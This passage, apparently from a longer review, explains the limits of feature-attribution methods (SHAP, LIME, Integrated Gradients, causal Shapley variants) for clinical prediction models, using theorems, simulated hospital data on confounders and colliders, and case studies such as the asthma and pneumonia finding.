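The first two theorems don't apply to simple models, but the one in *Sound Explanation for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Jia, Saowakon and colleagues, 2023) does. Jia and colleagues prove that no method can combine four properties that most people would want an attribution to have: additivity and completeness, both already described, plus specificity and baseline invariance. Specificity means that a feature the model never uses gets zero. Baseline invariance means that switching between two baselines with the same prediction doesn't change the ranking of the features.

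The proof uses the model F = x₁ − x₂ and the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, which gives an output of 1. The output is 0 when both features equal −1 and when both equal 1, so either point could serve as a baseline.

| Baseline (x₁, x₂) | Share of x₁ | Share of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the first baseline, x₁ is the main factor and x₂ counts against the prediction, whereas with the second, x₁ contributes nothing and x₂ accounts for everything.

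The two rows compare the case with different reference points, and both comparisons are correct, so one could argue that attributions don't need to be baseline-invariant. That is a good defence of the attribution as a description, provided that the baseline appears beside it. It doesn't help someone who wants to cite "the main factor" as a reason for a decision, because a hospital defending a decision could publish only true numbers and still choose whichever baseline put the more respectable feature first.

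Jia and colleagues propose that developers stop dividing the prediction among features and instead show people all the information that determines it. They call this a sound explanation. For example, one model might turn a patient's records into a short list of findings, such as abdominal pain or a history of cancer, and a second model might calculate the risk from that list alone. The list is then a sound explanation, because nothing outside it can affect the second model's output. The findings may still be wrong, since the first model might report abdominal pain in a patient who has none.

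They applied the idea to neural networks that predict two cancers 6 to 18 months before diagnosis, using the records of more than a million patients for each. They removed as many features as they could without making the predictions much worse. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who developed the cancer than to one who didn't.

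| Cancer | All features | AUC | Features kept | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic | 5,427 | 0.834 | 83 | 0.826 |
| Liver | 5,610 | 0.926 | 86 | 0.922 |

The pancreatic model kept known risk factors such as age, diabetes, pancreatitis and smoking, and less familiar ones such as how often the patient saw a doctor. The paper says that the shorter lists increase clinicians' confidence, but it doesn't report measuring this.

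A short list of features is good evidence of what a model leaves out. If the list doesn't include a patient's type of insurance, that feature can't have affected the prediction directly. A SHAP plot of a single patient can't guarantee this. But the list doesn't describe how the network combines the 83 features, and it could include a feature for a bad reason. For example, frequent visits may predict cancer because early symptoms send people to the doctor, in which case fewer visits would lower a patient's score without making cancer less likely.

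### Whether the top features decide the outcome

Whether the model would have decided differently without a feature depends on the cut-off as well as the attribution, though a reader who sees the feature at the top of a list may assume that it would have. In the worked example with a vasopressor and lactate, the patient's predicted risk was 28%, with shares of 0.08 for the drug and 0.10 for lactate. Suppose the hospital sends an alert when the risk reaches a certain level, and lactate can't fall below 1. Without the drug the model outputs 18%, and with the drug but a lactate of 1 it outputs 16%.

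The attribution is the same whether the cut-off for the alert is 20% or 15%. At 20%, changing either feature alone cancels the alert, so each feature is necessary and neither is sufficient. At 15%, changing either one alone leaves the alert in place, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary.

Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, tested this on models of income and credit. For 200 cases from each of three datasets, they used software to search for changes to the input that would reverse the model's decision. To measure how necessary a feature was, they let the software change only that feature and counted how often it succeeded. To measure how sufficient it was, they held the feature fixed and let the software change everything else.

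On a German credit dataset with 20 features, changing any one of the top three LIME or SHAP features reversed the decision in less than half of the attempts, and often in less than 30%. Changing the features outside the top three reversed it almost every time, but that comparison is uneven because it sets one feature against seventeen. The test of sufficiency is more informative. In two of the three datasets, changing only the other features could reverse nearly every decision, so keeping the top-ranked feature fixed did little to guarantee the outcome. The rankings still had some value, since higher-ranked features were generally more necessary.

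Mothilal and colleagues also studied a neural network that predicts from 222 features whether an emergency patient will be admitted to hospital. Changing LIME's third-ranked feature alone reversed the prediction almost twice as often as changing its first or second. In about a quarter of cases, that third feature was the triage nurse's urgency rating. LIME and SHAP also gave almost unrelated importance scores. LIME scored patients' reported symptoms highest, while SHAP gave its highest scores to demographic features such as race, gender and religion. Someone who used only LIME to check the model for unfairness might conclude that demographic features hardly mattered.

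### What a zero means

A hospital might want to use an attribution of zero to show that ethnicity played no part in a prediction. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, argue that a feature can be irrelevant in several senses, and that a method suited to one sense may mislead about another.

| Sense | A feature is irrelevant if |
|---|---|
| Functional | changing it never changes the model's output |
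| Statistical | it adds no information about the outcome to what the other features already provide |
| Risk-based | the best model without it predicts as well as the best model with it |
| Causal | changing it in the world doesn't change the outcome |

Even in simple cases, a feature can matter in one sense but not another. Suppose a drug improves survival only by raising blood pressure, and a model already has an accurate reading of the patient's blood pressure after treatment. Knowing whether the patient took the drug then adds no information, so an accurate model can ignore it, and the drug's attribution may be zero even though it saves lives. In another of their examples, an outcome occurs when exactly one of two fair coins lands heads. Neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, but the two together determine it.

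A zero doesn't even prove that the model ignores the feature. If changing a feature never affects the output, Integrated Gradients gives it zero, but the reverse doesn't follow, because positive and negative effects can cancel out. Shapley values, the averages behind SHAP, can cancel out in the same way. Suppose SHAP counts from one reference patient who has a normal lactate and isn't on the drug, and an invented model makes these predictions:

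| | Normal lactate | High lactate |
|---|---|---|
| No drug | 10% | 30% |
| Drug | 20% | 20% |

For a patient with high lactate who is on the drug, adding the drug first raises the prediction by 10 points, and adding it after lactate lowers the prediction by 10 points. The drug's average contribution is therefore zero, and lactate is credited with the whole 10-point difference between this patient's 20% and the reference patient's 10%. But if the doctor entered "no drug" for this patient, the prediction would rise to 30%. Raskutti and colleagues don't claim that such cancellation is common in practice, and the example doesn't show that most features with zero attribution affect the prediction. It does show that a hospital needs a different test before it can say that a feature played no part.

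Duplicate information causes a related problem. Suppose a dataset records patients' weight in both kilograms and pounds. One model uses only kilograms and another relies equally on both. They make the same prediction for every real patient, but pounds gets zero attribution in the first model and a positive share in the second. A similar problem arises when features are strongly correlated but not identical. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) reports that rankings of such features can flip when developers retrain the same model with a different random seed. After retraining, a lender might therefore have to give refused applicants a different main reason.

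### Simple models and direct questions

These theorems prove that attributions can fail, but they don't prove that attributions usually do. Models A, B and C were built to have the same attribution. A model fitted to real patients might never behave like model B, and developers can rule out such behaviour by requiring that the predicted risk never fall as lactate rises. Model C would still meet that requirement, so the doctor would know that a lower lactate couldn't raise the predicted risk, but not whether it would reduce it. Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues and by Mothilal and colleagues suggest that the problem also occurs in practice, though they can't establish how often it occurs in clinical models.

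For a linear model, an attribution can reveal exactly how the output depends on a feature. In the worked example, lactate's share was 0.10 and the patient's lactate was 2.5 above average. Dividing 0.10 by 2.5 gives 0.04, which is lactate's weight in the formula. Fokkema and colleagues likewise find that linear models, and some wider classes, allow attributions that are robust and also provide recourse. Attributions are therefore most reliable for simple models such as linear ones, but anyone who has a linear formula can read the weights directly and has little need for attributions.

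Developers can also build more complex models whose outputs are sums of visible parts. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) proves that using one part per feature can't work well when features act together. Suppose a drug and high lactate together add 20 points to a patient's risk, but neither adds anything alone. Giving each feature 10 points gets the total right but is wrong by 10 points for a patient who has only one of them, and no other pair of numbers has a smaller total error over the three cases. A single score of 20 for having both has no error. The paper also proves that suitable groups of features can remove the error for a broad class of formulas. Its method learns the groups from data and adds up a separate prediction for each group, so the explanation is the calculation itself. However, the reader has to understand why the features in a group belong together, and each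 group's prediction still comes from a neural network.

The simplest way to answer many questions about a model is to run it again. To learn whether a lactate of 3 would lower the patient's predicted risk, a doctor can enter 3 and see the new prediction, which is 20% from model A, 36% from model B and 28% from model C. This one extra run distinguishes three models that SHAP could not. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once the task is concretely defined, repeated runs like this can outperform many of the more complex attribution methods.

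This works only if the question is specific. One run is enough to find out whether the model would still send an alert if the lactate were 3. To find out how important lactate is, someone must first decide which changes count and what to hold fixed. The number of runs can also grow quickly. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 combinations, and thirty have more than a billion, so nobody can check every case in a large model. Some combinations would also describe patients who don't exist, such as one with severe shock and normal blood pressure, and the model's output for them may not mean much. An attribution can still be useful for choosing which questions to ask first.

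### A perfect account of the model

An analyst who could run a model on every possible input would know how it responds to any change. She could tell a hospital whether recorded race ever altered a prediction, and she could tell a patient which changes would move him across the cut-off. These answers would avoid every failure described above, but they would still describe only the model.

Two hospitals could use the same formula, in which being on a vasopressor adds 10 points to the predicted risk, and its predictions could match the death rates in both. In the first hospital, doctors assigned the drug at random in a trial, so the 10 points are evidence that the drug does harm. In the second, they gave it to the patients who looked most ill, and the drug might be saving lives. The analyst's account of the formula would be the same in both hospitals.

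She also could not tell either hospital whether a patient with a predicted risk of 28% should get the last intensive-care bed, no matter how many times she ran the model.

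## Simulated data: attributions compared with known causes

Hospital records don't show how treated patients would have fared without treatment, so researchers can't check an attribution against a drug's effect on a real patient. In a simulation they can, because they choose the effects themselves. They write rules for how illness, treatment and death depend on one another, generate patients from those rules, fit a model to the simulated data, and compare its attributions with the effects they built in. Like the theorems, a simulation can prove that a method sometimes goes wrong, but it can't show how often this happens in real hospitals.

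### Causal diagrams and interventions

A causal diagram has a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects. A third variable, B, can connect two others in several ways.

| B is a | Diagram | Example | Effect of holding B fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | A → B → C | drug → blood pressure → survival | hides the part of A's effect that passes through B |
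| Confounder | A ← B → C | drug ← severity → death | removes a misleading correlation between A and C |
| Collider | A → B ← C | breakfast → blood glucose ← diabetes | creates a misleading correlation between A and C |

Holding B fixed means comparing only patients who have the same value of B. The collider is the least intuitive case. A doctor can't tell whether a patient has diabetes from whether she ate breakfast. But if her glucose is high, learning that she hasn't eaten makes diabetes a more likely explanation.

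The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation do(X = x) for an intervention that sets X to x regardless of what would normally determine it. The intervention deletes every arrow pointing to X in the diagram. The fact that a patient is on a drug is evidence that her doctor thought she was very ill. If a hospital put every patient on the drug, written do(drug = 1), being on it would no longer be evidence of what her doctor thought. The death rate among patients who are on the drug can therefore differ greatly from the death rate under do(drug = 1).

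### A life-saving drug with a positive share

Suppose a simulated hospital has 1,000 patients, and its doctors give a drug mostly to those who are severely ill.

| Illness | Patients | On the drug | Risk of death on the drug | Risk of death off the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 200 | 180 | 30% | 40% |
| Mild | 800 | 80 | 4% | 5% |

The drug helps both groups. If everyone took it, 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 4 = 9.2% of patients would die. If nobody took it, 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12% would die. The drug therefore lowers the death rate by 2.8 percentage points on average.

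Suppose a developer fits a model that has the drug as its only feature. Among the 260 treated patients, expected deaths are 180 × 0.30 + 80 × 0.04 = 57.2, or 22.0%. Among the 740 untreated patients, they are 20 × 0.40 + 720 × 0.05 = 44, or 5.9%. The model reproduces these rates, and its average prediction is 10.1%. For a treated patient, the drug's share is therefore 22.0 − 10.1 = +11.9 percentage points. This describes the model correctly, but a doctor who mistook it for the drug's effect would stop a treatment that lowers the risk of death.

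The developer can add severity as a second feature, so that the model outputs exactly the four risks in the table. For a severely ill patient on the drug it outputs 30%, which leaves 19.9 points above the baseline to divide between the two features. SHAP adds the features in both orders, so it needs a prediction for the stage at which only one of them is known. There are two common rules for filling in the other:

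- The conditional rule fills in the missing feature from patients who share the known value.
- The independent rule, which papers also call marginal or interventional, fills it in from all patients, whatever the known value.

When only the drug is known, the conditional rule gives 22.0%, because 180 of the 260 treated patients are severely ill. The independent rule uses the hospital-wide share of severe patients, 20%, and gives 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 4 = 9.2%. When only severity is known, the conditional rule gives 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 40 = 31.0%, because 90% of severe patients are on the drug. The independent rule uses the hospital-wide share of patients on the drug, 26%, and gives 0.26 × 30 + 0.74 × 40 = 37.4%.

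| | Conditional rule | Independent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing known | 10.1% | 10.1% |
| Only the drug known | 22.0% | 9.2% |
| Only severity known | 31.0% | 37.4% |
| Both known | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Drug's contribution if added first | +11.9 | −0.9 |
| Drug's contribution if added second | −1.0 | −7.4 |
| Drug's share (the average) | +5.4 | −4.2 |

The drug's true effect on a severely ill patient is 30 − 40 = −10 points, and neither share matches it. The conditional share has the wrong sign because half of it comes from the same confounded comparison as in the first model. The independent share has the right sign but is too small, because SHAP measures it from an average that already includes treated patients. The contribution of −7.4 is the full effect of −10 multiplied by 0.74, the proportion of patients who aren't on the drug.

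The doctor can get the right answer by running the model twice. It outputs 30% for a severe patient on the drug and 40% for a severe patient not on it. This works only because severity is the sole confounder in the simulation and the model includes it.

### Which rule is right

Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules give the same shares when the features are independent. Otherwise, the shares can differ, even in sign. The original SHAP paper defined its values with the conditional rule but approximated them with the independent rule. Researchers have since disagreed about whether the definition or the approximation was the mistake.

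Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum defend the independent rule in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019). In their example, a model outputs its first feature and ignores the second, but the two features are always equal in the data. Each is 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, so the baseline is 0.5. When both features equal 1, the conditional rule gives each 0.25, because the first can be inferred from the second. The independent rule gives the first feature 0.5 and the second 0, which is correct because the model ignores the second.

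Their argument depends on the difference between a property of the patient and the number someone enters for it in the model. Changing the entry for the drug doesn't change the entry for severity, even if the two go together in real patients. The independent rule therefore describes interventions on the model's inputs. It can be applied without knowing what causes what outside the computer, and for the same reason it doesn't show what those causes are. Other methods with "causal" in their names have the same limit. For example, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Attribution with Necessity and Sufficiency via Dual-stage Perturbation Test*, study what causes the model's prediction to change, not what causes the real outcome.

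Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, defend the conditional rule on the grounds that, at each stage, the conditional average is the guess at the final prediction with the smallest expected squared error, given the features known so far. They warn that assuming that features are independent can produce very wrong explanations even for a linear model. In the simulated hospital, the independent rule calculates as if only 26% of severe patients were on the drug, when 90% are. With more features, it can combine values that no patient would have together.

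Both groups ran simulations, but each measured success by its own definition. Janzing and colleagues used linear models and defined a feature's correct share as its weight multiplied by its distance from the average. The independent rule always gives that answer for a linear model, apart from sampling error, so it was bound to score best. Aas and colleagues report that their method comes closer to the true Shapley values, but they define the true values by the conditional rule. These experiments show that each method can calculate the quantity it was designed to calculate, but not which quantity a doctor should want.

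Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges and Opportunities of Shapley values in a Clinical Context*, argue that the choice between the conditional and independent rules should depend on the clinical question. They imagine an algorithm that offers surgery to all men and no women, in a population where men are more likely to benefit from it. The algorithm ignores whether a patient is likely to benefit, but the conditional rule still gives that feature a positive share, which makes the algorithm look fairer than it is. The independent rule gives the feature zero. However, they think neither rule is enough for someone who has to justify a clinical decision, and they recommend versions of Shapley values that use causal knowledge.

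### Breakfast and diabetes

In the hospital example, adding the confounder to the model made it possible to recover the drug's effect. Adding a collider can do the opposite, as a simulation by Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, demonstrates. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The simulation generates glucose readings from this rule:

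glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrate + 40 × diabetes + noise

Carbohydrate is the amount eaten at breakfast, in grams, and diabetes equals 1 for patients who have the disease and 0 for those who don't. The noise has an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10. 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has no influence on which patients have it.

Suppose the reading is 130. If the patient ate 100 g of carbohydrate, the expected reading is 125 without diabetes and 165 with it. The actual reading is 5 above the first figure and 35 below the second, so it is about 400 times as likely without diabetes as with it. Given that 15% of patients have diabetes, her chance of having it is about 0.04%. If she ate only 20 g, the expected readings are 93 and 133. A reading of 130 is then about 900 times as likely with diabetes as without it, and her chance of having it is 99.4%.

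A good model will reproduce these figures, and a sensible doctor would reason the same way, since a large breakfast accounts for a high reading and so makes it weaker evidence of diabetes. But the attribution can mislead. Knowing only the amount of carbohydrate leaves the chance of diabetes at 15%, and knowing only that the glucose reading is 130 raises it to 17.7%. Under the conditional rule, carbohydrate therefore contributes nothing if it comes first. If it comes second, it moves the prediction from 17.7% to 99.4% for the small breakfast, or to 0.04% for the large one. Averaged over the two orders, the attribution to carbohydrate is +40.8 points after 20 g and −8.8 points after 100 g. A patient could easily conclude from these values that large breakfasts protect against diabetes.

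Martin and Haufe built a second simulation in which the patients do skip breakfast and the model predicts diabetes from body mass index (BMI), blood glucose and long-term average blood sugar. In this simulation, as in reality, a high BMI raises the risk of diabetes, but in the ordinary Shapley values it counts against diabetes. Both BMI and diabetes raise the two blood measurements, which makes those measurements colliders. When a patient with a high BMI has moderately raised glucose, her weight explains some of the rise, so the glucose reading is weaker evidence of diabetes.

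A developer who adds every available measurement to address confounding may therefore create new misleading attributions. The predictions may well improve too, so testing their accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Shapley values that use a causal diagram

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) replaces both filling-in rules with an intervention. At each stage, the method sets the known features to the patient's values and fills in the rest as they would respond in the real world. In the hospital, severity influences who gets the drug, so when severity is set to "severe", 90% of patients receive it and the average prediction is 31.0%. Setting the drug doesn't change how ill patients were beforehand, so the average prediction is 9.2%. The drug's contributions are −0.9 and −1.0, and its share rounds to −1.0.

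The method is meant to credit a feature for the effects it has through other features. Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with a model of bicycle rentals that takes season and temperature as features but uses only temperature. It is 13 °C on two days, one in winter and one in autumn. To put numbers on the example, suppose the model adds 10 rentals for every degree above a yearly average of 10 °C, and that the average is 4 °C in winter and 15 °C in autumn. The model then predicts 30 rentals above the baseline on both days.

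| Method | Winter day: season | Winter day: temperature | Autumn day: season | Autumn day: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, independent rule | 0 | +30 | 0 | +30 |
| Causal Shapley values | −30 | +60 | +25 | +5 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | −60 | +90 | +50 | −20 |

If season comes first on the winter day, it lowers the expected temperature by 6 degrees and the expected prediction by 60 rentals. The actual temperature then adds 90. If temperature comes first, it adds 30 and season adds nothing. Causal Shapley values average the two orders. Unlike the independent rule, they account for 13 °C being warm for winter and cool for autumn. But they also give season a share, although changing only the season input would not change the model's prediction, so they are a worse guide to the model itself.

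The evidence for causal Shapley values is mainly mathematical. Heskes and colleagues worked out the shares for four causal diagrams that would all produce the same data, and argue that only their method treats each one sensibly. In one diagram, the season affects the temperature, and a model of hotel bookings uses only the season. Raising the temperature wouldn't change the season, so causal Shapley values give temperature zero. The conditional rule gives it a share because a warm day is evidence of summer.

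Asymmetric Shapley values, which Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed, need less information. A user needs to know only which features come before others in the causal order. The method keeps the conditional rule but uses only the orderings in which causes precede their effects. In the hospital, severity comes first and moves the prediction to 31.0%, and the drug then contributes −1.0. This removes the distortion from confounding if the confounder is one of the features.

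But a causal order leaves out some of the information in a causal diagram. Heskes and colleagues give the example of obesity and sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing stops repeatedly during sleep. The two may go together because each makes the other worse, or because some genetic trait causes both. Asymmetric Shapley values are the same in either case, whereas causal Shapley values differ. Asymmetric values can also change when a causal link with no effect is added. For a model that correctly predicts the earlier two-coin outcome, ordinary Shapley values give each coin a share of 0.25 when exactly one lands heads. Placing the first coin before the second in the causal order, even though it has no influence on the second, changes the shares to 0 for the first coin and 0.5 for the second.

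### Learning the diagram from data

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, try to spare users from drawing a diagram. Their software begins by linking every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables become unrelated once certain others are held fixed, then uses the colliders it finds to work out the direction of some of the remaining links. A second algorithm estimates each link's strength. Causal SHAP fills in missing features according to this diagram, multiplies each feature's share by its portion of the total estimated causal effect, and rescales the results to obey the sum rule.

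In the first simulation, smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer, and both also lead people to drink coffee, which is harmless. The software recovered the correct diagram. Kernel SHAP, a widely used version that follows the independent rule, gave coffee a score of 1.95, while Causal SHAP gave it zero. This is an improvement for anyone using the scores to give health advice, because Kernel SHAP's score could lead them to advise smokers to give up coffee.

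The evidence that the other scores are right is weaker. Ng and colleagues removed the misleading features, ran ordinary SHAP, and treated the resulting scores as the truth. In the lung cancer simulation, Causal SHAP gave smoking a score of 5.35, compared with a reference score of 5.22. In a second simulation, about heart disease, it gave sleep 2.24, compared with 3.64. The reference scores are themselves attributions, so even a perfect match wouldn't show that a score equals the effect of an intervention.

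They also tested the method on real data about irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer. They added features in the order each method ranked them and measured how accurate the predictions became. For irritable bowel syndrome, Causal SHAP reached an AUC of 0.859 and Kernel SHAP 0.855, with a standard deviation between runs of more than 0.02. For colorectal cancer, the figures were 0.627 and 0.626. These differences are tiny, and AUC measures how well the top features predict the outcome, not whether they cause it.

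### Removing collider bias

Martin and Haufe designed cc-Shapley ("causal context Shapley") for problems like the breakfast example. It treats the feature being judged as observed, as usual, but treats the other features as if someone had set their values. If someone sets a patient's glucose to 130, the reading no longer depends on her breakfast or on whether she has diabetes. Her breakfast then reveals nothing about diabetes, so carbohydrate gets a share of exactly zero. In the BMI simulation, cc-Shapley restores the positive relation between a high BMI and diabetes.

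They also generated 3,000 random systems with linear relations and eight features each. Observing a second feature that acted mainly as a collider changed the apparent importance of the first, but setting the second feature by intervention did not. An algorithm recovered the diagrams from the data, but it was designed for linear relations and noise that doesn't follow a bell curve, both of which the simulations had. In a test on real measurements of proteins in cells, one protein had a slightly positive relation with the target when considered alone. cc-Shapley kept that relation, while ordinary Shapley values made it mixed or negative. This test compares one statistical association with another, not with the result of changing a protein's concentration.

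cc-Shapley removes collider bias, but its values still don't measure causal effects. After the 20 g breakfast, it gives glucose 43.6 points, although in the simulation diabetes raises glucose and not the other way round, so lowering the patient's glucose wouldn't cure her. Martin and Haufe accept this on purpose, because they want informative symptoms to count as important. They point out that an earlier method, do-Shapley, gives both carbohydrate and glucose zero. Zero is correct if the values are meant to show what causes diabetes in the simulation. The cc-Shapley values also break the sum rule, since the prediction of 99.4% is 84.4 points above the baseline and the two shares add up to only 43.6.

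Because cc-Shapley keeps each feature's ordinary association with the outcome, it doesn't remove confounding from the hospital example. When the drug comes first, it still contributes +11.9 points, and when severity comes first, it contributes −1.0. These are the drug's shares for the severely ill patient under each method:

| Method | Causal knowledge it needs | Drug's share |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, conditional rule | none | +5.4 |
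| SHAP, independent rule | none | −4.2 |
| Causal Shapley values | a diagram, which may be partial | −1.0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley values | a causal order, which may be partial | −1.0 |
| Causal SHAP, if given the right diagram | no hidden variables | about −0.1 |
| cc-Shapley | a full diagram | +5.4 |

None of these is close to the true effect of −10. The methods that use the right diagram to deal with confounding are further from it than ordinary SHAP with the independent rule, because they compare the patient with what usually happens to people like her. Since 90% of severe patients receive the drug, learning that she does too lowers her expected risk only from 31% to 30%. If doctors gave the drug to just 10% of severe patients, their average risk would be 39% and the asymmetric share would be −9.0, even though the drug would be no more effective than before.

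### Where the diagram comes from

The same 1,000 records could have come from a hospital where the drug is harmful. Suppose that doctors there assign the drug at random, and that "severe" describes a patient's condition a day after treatment. The drug itself makes patients severely ill. Of the 260 who take it, 180 are severely ill a day later, compared with 20 of the 740 who don't. Severity is now a mediator, not a confounder, so comparing patients of equal severity would hide most of the harm. The simple comparison of death rates, 22.0% with the drug and 5.9% without it, would correctly show that the drug raises the death rate by 16.1 percentage points.

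The model and its SHAP values would be the same as before. The causal Shapley value would change from −1.0 to +2.2, but only because the analyst had supplied a different diagram. Software that learns diagrams from data couldn't determine which diagram is right either. Each pair among severity, the drug and death is related, even when the third is held fixed, so the algorithm in Causal SHAP would keep all three links but couldn't determine their directions. It also assumes that no hidden variable affects the data, which is hard to defend when doctors base decisions on things they don't record.

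The missing information must come from outside the model. Here, knowing whether the staff recorded severity before or after giving the drug would be enough. Other diagrams require knowing how doctors choose treatments, what a laboratory test responds to, or what earlier experiments found. Ter-Minassian and colleagues recommend causal versions of Shapley values for justifying clinical decisions, but advise against using them when nobody knows enough to draw the diagram, because a wrong diagram can force the explanation to fit false causal assumptions.

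An analyst who has the right diagram can estimate the drug's effect without Shapley values, by comparing treated and untreated patients of equal severity. This gives −10 points for severe patients and −1 for mild ones, though the comparison is rarely so easy with real records. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest of the causal methods, which assigns shares of a prediction to the arrows of a diagram that the user supplies. Its stated goal is to explain individual predictions, not to estimate causal effects in a population.

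## Patient data: what attributions in clinical models have turned out to mean

With real patients, nobody knows the true effects in advance, but doctors often know how a hospital treated the people in its records. That knowledge has repeatedly changed how people interpret a model's features.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Researchers in the United States found the best-known misleading feature in medical prediction without using any attribution method. In the 1990s, they trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. The most accurate model was a neural network that nobody could interpret. Another was a set of written rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of death.

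*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that the pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that these patients died less often than others. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept their risk low. The researchers decided not to use the neural network because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that no rule had exposed.

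The 2015 paper fits a newer kind of readable model to pneumonia records. This model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus terms for some pairs of features, so a doctor can see everything asthma contributes. Asthma again lowers the predicted risk. Developers can delete or redraw the asthma term, but deleting it doesn't reveal how many asthmatic patients would die at home. The records can't show this if hospitals sent nearly all of them to intensive care.

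Someone who looked at the SHAP values of individual asthmatic patients could have found the same thing. Most clinical papers use SHAP to rank features across all patients, and such a ranking might have hidden it. These rankings usually average the absolute values of each feature's attributions. For a yes-or-no feature in a linear model, that average is 2 × p × (1 − p) × |weight|, where p is the proportion of patients who have the feature. Suppose 5% of patients have asthma and it lowers the predicted risk by 4 percentage points. Its average is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 4 = 0.38 points. A feature that half the patients have, and that changes the risk by 1 point, averages 0.5 points and ranks higher.

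### Treatments recorded during surgery

Researchers now often warn readers about this problem themselves. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model*, used the records of 173,990 operations at a hospital in Seoul and another in Chengdu. In 862 cases (0.5%), the patient died before leaving hospital. Their neural network processes data from each operation in five-minute steps and combines it with what doctors knew beforehand. It is good at separating patients who die from those who survive, with an AUC of 0.94 in Seoul and 0.91 in Chengdu.

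Huang and colleagues then applied Integrated Gradients. Heart rate had the largest average attribution at both hospitals. Diastolic blood pressure, oxygen concentration, peak airway pressure and an index of the depth of anaesthesia also had high attributions. Staff influence all of these measurements when they choose how much oxygen to give, adjust the breathing machine, and use drugs that change heart rate and blood pressure. A high attribution for oxygen could therefore reflect failing lungs, the anaesthetist's response to them, or both.

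Huang and colleagues give the example of vasopressors, which may receive a high attribution because their use indicates the unstable circulation that led doctors to give them. They base this explanation on medical knowledge and don't test it.

| Uses they accept | Uses they reject |
|---|---|
| Checking whether the model relies on clinically plausible signals | Ranking independent causes of death |
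| Explaining why one patient's score is high | Changing a drug only because its attribution is high |
| Suggesting hypotheses for later studies | Replacing doctors' judgement about which problems are reversible |

They also want any screen that shows attributions to doctors to carry a warning that the numbers aren't causal.

High scores are hard to explain because the model's scores are badly off. In the Seoul test data, 0.65% of patients died, yet the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 5.4 percentage points. One likely reason is that the developers gave deaths extra weight during training, which pushes predictions up. At a cut-off that caught 81% of the deaths in Chengdu, only about 2 in 100 alerts were for patients who died. Attributions divide inflated scores and false alarms among the input features in the same way as correct predictions. Huang and colleagues conclude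 that each hospital would have to recalibrate the model before using it.

The baseline causes another difficulty. For measurements such as heart rate, it is the average in the training data, which makes sense. But the model records the type of surgery as a series of yes-or-no features, and the baseline sets them all to "no". The attribution for chest surgery therefore compares the patient with someone who had no surgery. The paper warns against reading it as a comparison with another operation.

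In one case, a 70-year-old woman was having respiratory surgery, and the attributions for several measurements grew towards the end of the operation. This shows only that the later readings moved the prediction more. A doctor might take it as a sign that she was getting worse, but Huang and colleagues caution against treating it as direct evidence of deterioration.

### A search for shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the outcome in the available data but that developers don't want the model to rely on, such as the patient ID number that correlated with a diagnosis. Models that use shortcuts may fail at another hospital, so finding shortcuts is one of the most practical uses of attributions.

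Borges (2026), in *Auditing shortcut learning and misclassification in artificial intelligence-based breast cancer genomic subtyping*, looked for shortcuts in a model that sorts breast tumours into subtypes. Laboratories normally assign these subtypes by measuring gene activity, but the model predicted them from five clinical features: age, tumour stage, and whether the tumour tested positive for the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor and the protein HER2. For each of 691 patients, Borges changed one feature at a time, for instance from HER2-negative to HER2-positive, and recorded how the predicted probabilities moved.

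On average, changing HER2 to positive raised the probability of the "HER2-enriched" subtype by 29 percentage points. Changing the progesterone receptor to positive lowered the probability of the "basal-like" subtype by 34 points. Changing age or the oestrogen receptor shifted probabilities by at most 1 point. Ranking the features by these effects gave much the same order as SHAP, with a correlation of 0.91.

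Borges concludes that the model used HER2 and the progesterone receptor as shortcuts in place of genetic information. But the model never received genetic information, so it couldn't have ignored it. It used the most informative of the five features it had, and a HER2 test should be expected to help predict a subtype named after HER2. The paper also doesn't report how often the model predicted the wrong subtype, so it can't show that relying on these features led to misclassification.

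The oestrogen receptor can be important to the tumour's biology despite its low score. Tumours that test positive for one hormone receptor often test positive for the other, so the progesterone result may give the model much of the same information.

A better test would give a model both gene activity and the receptor results, then try it on tumours where the two indicate different subtypes. If its predictions matched the receptor results and were wrong, the model would be relying on a shortcut. Attributions could help researchers choose which features to test. Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on the model's purpose, since receptor results would be acceptable inputs for a hospital that can't afford genetic tests.

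### Attributions read as causal effects

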